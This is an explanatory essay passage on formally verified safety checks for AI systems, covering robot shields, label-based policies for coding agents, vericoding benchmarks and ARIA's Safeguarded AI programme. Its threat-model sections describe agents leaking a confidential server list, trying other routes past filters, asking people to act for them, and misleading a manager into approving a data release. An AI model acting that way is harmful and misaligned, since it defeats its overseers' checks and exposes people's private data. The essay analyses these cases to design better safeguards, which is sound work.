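Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) point out in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* that checking every action with a shield can be too slow for a robot that acts many times a second, and that the shield's replacement action may be a poor choice for the task. Verification-guided shielding reduces both problems. Before anyone uses the robot, a verifier looks for regions of inputs where the network already obeys the rules. The shield then operates only outside those regions.

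### A small network with the last word

No verifier can do this for a large model that interprets pictures and language. FEARL, the system that Corsi and colleagues built, therefore divides the robot's controller into two networks. The large one reads the camera image and the instruction and condenses them into a short list of numbers z, each between −1 and 1. The small one, with two layers of 32 units, receives z together with readings s from simple sensors, such as 11 laser measurements of distance, and chooses the action. The property to verify is

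$$\forall s \in R,\ \forall z \in [-1,1]^k:\quad S(s, z) \notin \mathrm{Unsafe}(R)$$

where S is the small network and k is the length of z. For example, R might contain all readings with an obstacle just ahead, and the unsafe action might be driving forward. Because the property covers every possible z, it would hold whatever the large network sees, misunderstands or intends.

Corsi and colleagues tried FEARL on three simulated tasks, one of them with two different large networks:

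| Task | Inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple two-dimensional arena | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% |
| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% |
| Outdoor robot | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% |

With the shield, there were no violations on any task. The shield replaced at most 1.13% of actions, but this lowered the off-the-shelf model's success rate by 12 points.

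The researchers also ran the indoor system on a real wheeled robot. In 18 runs with the shield, the robot reached its goal 11 times and never collided. Without the shield, it reached the goal equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs. This is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are only enough to conclude that the collision rate is probably below about 15%. Any stronger assurance has to come from the verification.

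That verification is weaker than a proof, because the verifier tests only a sample of points in each region. In the simulations, the researchers aimed for 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified volume was unsafe. The shield is off in that volume, and robots don't spend their time evenly across the possible inputs. If the indoor robot spent all its time in 1% of the input space, Corsi and colleagues' formula would allow violations in up to 39% of steps. The large network also chooses z, so a hostile one could steer towards the unsafe points. A shield that checked every action would remove this weakness but slow the system down. A sound verifier might also remove it, since the small network has only 64 hidden units.

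### Rules for software agents

Whether a software agent's action is harmful often depends on what the agent did earlier. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that uploads a status report to a website, then copies a confidential list of servers into the report and runs the same upload command again. A filter that checks one command at a time can't tell the two uploads apart. The Tether system, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, allows the first and blocks the second.

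Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network request. It tracks which files the command reads and writes, and translates this into simple actions such as "copy" and "upload". Every file has a label, such as public, internal, sensitive or secret. A copy inherits the label of the original, and a file made from several others takes the most restrictive of their labels. The agent also has a label, which becomes more restrictive when the agent reads more sensitive data. Whatever the agent writes afterwards inherits that label. If the rules allow all the actions, Tether applies the changes to the real file system. Otherwise, it discards them.

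Tether assumes that everything the agent has read may have influenced everything it writes, rather than trying to find out whether the model used a secret when it wrote a file. Ignorance about the model's reasoning therefore leads to unnecessary blocking, not to leaks.

The rules are written in Lean, which can also check proofs about them. Sistla and colleagues' main policy has 24 rules, and they proved seven properties of it for sequences of actions of any length, including that secret data never leaves the local network. A language model helped write the proofs, but nobody has to trust the model, because Lean checks the proofs. The proofs cover the simple actions, but not the translation into them from what the computer actually does. The researchers tested that translation but did not prove it correct.

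On recordings of coding agents at work, Tether blocked all 344 harmful sessions within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. A monitor based on a language model, given the same rules, caught 89.2% of the harmful sessions and wrongly stopped 3.5% of the harmless ones. Seventeen of Tether's false alarms came from agents opening sensitive files, for example with a search that opens every file on the computer, because Tether has to treat every opened file as read.

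Labels could also help the email assistant, for which strict noninterference would forbid telling customers when their own orders will arrive. Suppose that each record's label lists the people who may learn its contents. After the assistant has read records with labels L₁ to Lₙ, the mail server lets it write only to people in

$$L_1 \cap L_2 \cap \dots \cap L_n$$

When the assistant has read only Anna's record, it may write to Anna and to the staff. If it then reads Ben's record, it may write only to the staff. It can serve both customers if the company restarts it for each one, keeping no notes from the previous session. The proof would depend on the labels, the mail server and the restart, not on the language model.

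Whoever writes such rules can make mistakes. Mondl and Maisel (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, have a language model translate an agent's written instructions into formal rules, which a separate program enforces. Even correct rules can still interact badly. *Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) tests ways of finding such interactions in 832 sets of medical rules. In some sets, one rule forbids a dangerous drug and a higher-priority rule allows it. An automatic solver found all 612 faulty sets and cleared the other 220. Testing 1,000 random cases per set missed 43 of the faulty sets. A leading language model also found every fault but did not prove that the remaining sets were safe.

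The same researchers encoded a published guideline for babies with a fever and deliberately left out one blood test. The solver produced a counterexample, a 22-day-old baby with an abnormal result whom the faulty rules would send home. These experiments checked the rules, not an AI agent following them.

Blocking unsafe actions doesn't ensure that an agent does useful work. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a filter blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. An agent that keeps trying is likely to get past an imperfect filter. If each unsafe attempt has a 6% chance of getting through, there is a 71% chance that at least one of 20 will. A sound shield doesn't have this weakness, but an agent behind one may still fail its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026),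 however, reports that simple checks on an agent's actions raised its success rate on one benchmark by stopping mistakes that would have silently corrupted a database and made the task impossible.

### Code that comes with a proof

When an AI's job is to write software, it can supply a proof with each program, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose, and a checker can then accept or reject it. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, call writing such programs from a formal specification vericoding. One of their tasks is to add two binary numbers, each given as a list of digits with the smallest place first. The specification defines the value of a list as its first digit plus twice the value of the rest, and then requires that

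$$\mathrm{value}(\mathrm{add}(u, v)) = \mathrm{value}(u) + \mathrm{value}(v)$$

and that the result contain only zeros and ones. The AI may use any method of addition.

In November 2025, Tegmark reported that AI systems had succeeded at 82% of such tasks in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures come from a benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, which counts a task as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code.

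Success rates differ between languages partly because some tools do more of the proof than others. Dafny passes most of it to an automatic solver, while in Lean the model has to construct more of it. But people who rely on Dafny have to trust that solver, which is a much larger program than the small core that checks proofs in Lean. Dafny, which has the highest success rate, is therefore also the furthest from Tegmark's ideal of a tiny checker.

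Results have improved quickly. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), a thesis that Tegmark supervised, reports that GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 Lean tasks selected from the same benchmark. This figure isn't directly comparable with 27%, because GPT-5.4 could search Lean's mathematical library and had up to 50 attempts per task, while the earlier models usually had five. On the easier task of supplying proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best single model in 2025 succeeded with 89.2% of 782 programs, and *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reached 92.7%.

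Whole software projects are harder to write and prove correct than single functions. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) assembled 43 projects with a total of 743 functions and 2,705 specifications. The strongest agent wrote and proved everything in 27 of the projects. On ten others, no agent succeeded. On the hard projects, agents tended to try to prove each specification separately instead of proving general facts that they could reuse. They also rewrote functions in ways that broke proofs elsewhere in the project.

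Dafny can accept nearly all of a system's programs while proving little about them. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced another group's system with Claude Opus 4.7 and gave it a standard set of programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the resulting programs. But only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a proof that referred to a separately defined specification, and 94.7% contained no formal statement about their result. Dafny had proved only basic facts about that 94.7%, such as that each program eventually stops.

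Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their successes by hand and judged that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations from another language. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification is impossible to satisfy, which exposed errors that human reviewers had missed. This method doesn't catch specifications that are too weak, because those are easy to satisfy.

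Even a good specification leaves the AI some choice. Suppose a hospital asks an AI for a program that assigns shifts, and specifies that no nurse works more than five a week. A program that always gives the same nurses the night shifts would meet this specification. If the AI isn't trustworthy, people have to assume that it may pick the worst program the specification allows.

### Replacing the network with a program

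Vericoding works only if a person knows what the program should do. Tegmark also hopes to use algorithms that neural networks discover on their own. In 2024 his group published MIPS, a method that turns small trained networks into Python programs. Each network reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a few numbers as its memory. MIPS tries to represent the memory as whole numbers, records how each input changes them, and searches for a short formula that fits the record. For example, a network that adds binary numbers has to remember only the carry. The new carry is 1 if at least two of the three digits being added (one from each number, plus the old carry) are 1.

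MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not. GPT-4, which wrote programs directly, solved 30. Current models program far better than GPT-4 did, so the comparison is dated.

Tegmark's more recent proposal relies on AI systems that write out what they know. In the November 2025 talk, he said that a cat can't put any of its knowledge into code, while a person can put in a modest part. He conjectured that this share grows with intelligence, so a superintelligent system could write much of what it knows as verified software. He said that if Bengio invented a new way to fly a rocket, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it, rather than send him up to steer. At the time, Tegmark's collaborators were applying these tools to the messaging app Signal.

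The conjecture is plausible for algorithms with a clear purpose, such as steering a rocket or encrypting a message. It is much less convincing for skills such as recognising a face or holding a conversation. An AI might be able to write such a skill as a program, but the program could be as long and obscure as the neural network it replaced. People could still prove narrow facts about the program, such as that it never opens a network connection, but a shield could enforce that rule on the original neural network.

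### How the Safeguarded AI programme changed course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple was the programme's first director, and its original plan, from early 2024, closely followed the idea of guaranteed safe AI. The programme was meant to show that AI could do valuable work, such as balancing an electricity grid, under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper", which verifies the AI's output before anyone acts on it. ARIA set aside £18 million to train specialised AI systems for this work.

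In November 2025 ARIA dropped that machine-learning track just before applications were due to close. Dalrymple explained in the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the money to software tools for modelling and proof.

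ARIA then redirected the programme's applications from physical systems towards cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan relied on the possibility that companies would not make high-risk AI openly available, which events proved wrong.

Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, sets out the programme's new direction in its revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026). Ammann judges that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on verifying what AI produces, including code, chip designs and control systems, so that society can better withstand attacks and failures. Dalrymple's leading example in the interview was a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. An American military research programme provides a good precedent. Its testers made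 sustained attacks on real machines, including a helicopter that carries people, and verified software such as seL4 withstood them.

The new aim is more achievable but different. A verified firewall resists every attack that its specification covers, whether a person or an AI is behind it, but it doesn't constrain an AI working elsewhere. Ammann also acknowledges that how much AI agents can help people still depends on how aligned and reliable those agents are. Even with a checker to reject bad proofs, people need a model that produces good ones. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to judge its results.

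### Harm that passes every check

A guarantee about actions covers only the actions that reach the check. Tether can't track what happens inside a database or in a process that keeps running after a command finishes, so the safe policy is to forbid both, which makes the agent less useful. An agent can also bypass the check by asking a person to act for it. If the email assistant can't send a file, it can ask an employee to send it.

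The check must also be able to recognise a violation. FEARL's small network receives distances and positions, so its rules can forbid driving into a table but not putting a glass too close to the table's edge. Sistla and colleagues give the example of a software agent that maliciously changes a program in a file it is allowed to edit, which no rule about files and network connections forbids. They found that 28.2% of the sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required someone or something to judge the meaning of what the agent wrote. A trained classifier could make that judgement, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier being right.

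A monitor can't enforce some rules because it sees only one run as it happens. It can stop a forbidden step, but it can't make an agent eventually take a required one, such as reporting a fault. It also can't establish noninterference exactly, because that requires comparing two runs. Tether's labels avoid the need for this comparison only by blocking some harmless messages.

The most serious gap is that the assistant can mislead the people who approve its actions. Suppose the mail server releases a customer's record only after a manager has approved sending it to that recipient. The assistant falsely tells the manager that the customer's lawyer has asked for the record. The manager approves, the server confirms the approval, and the record goes to a stranger, even though every component has met its specification. The company could add a check that the lawyer's request exists, but the assistant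 might instead mislead the manager with carefully selected true statements. A rule against misleading people would cover both cases, but it depends on what the manager comes to believe and perhaps on what the assistant intended, and no filter on actions can observe either.

Developers can reduce this risk by limiting what the AI may say. In the strictest version, people would ask it only mathematical questions with yes-or-no answers, and a checker would release an answer only if it came with a valid proof. Such a system would have almost no chance to flatter or frighten anyone, but it also couldn't explain a diagnosis or answer a customer's letter.
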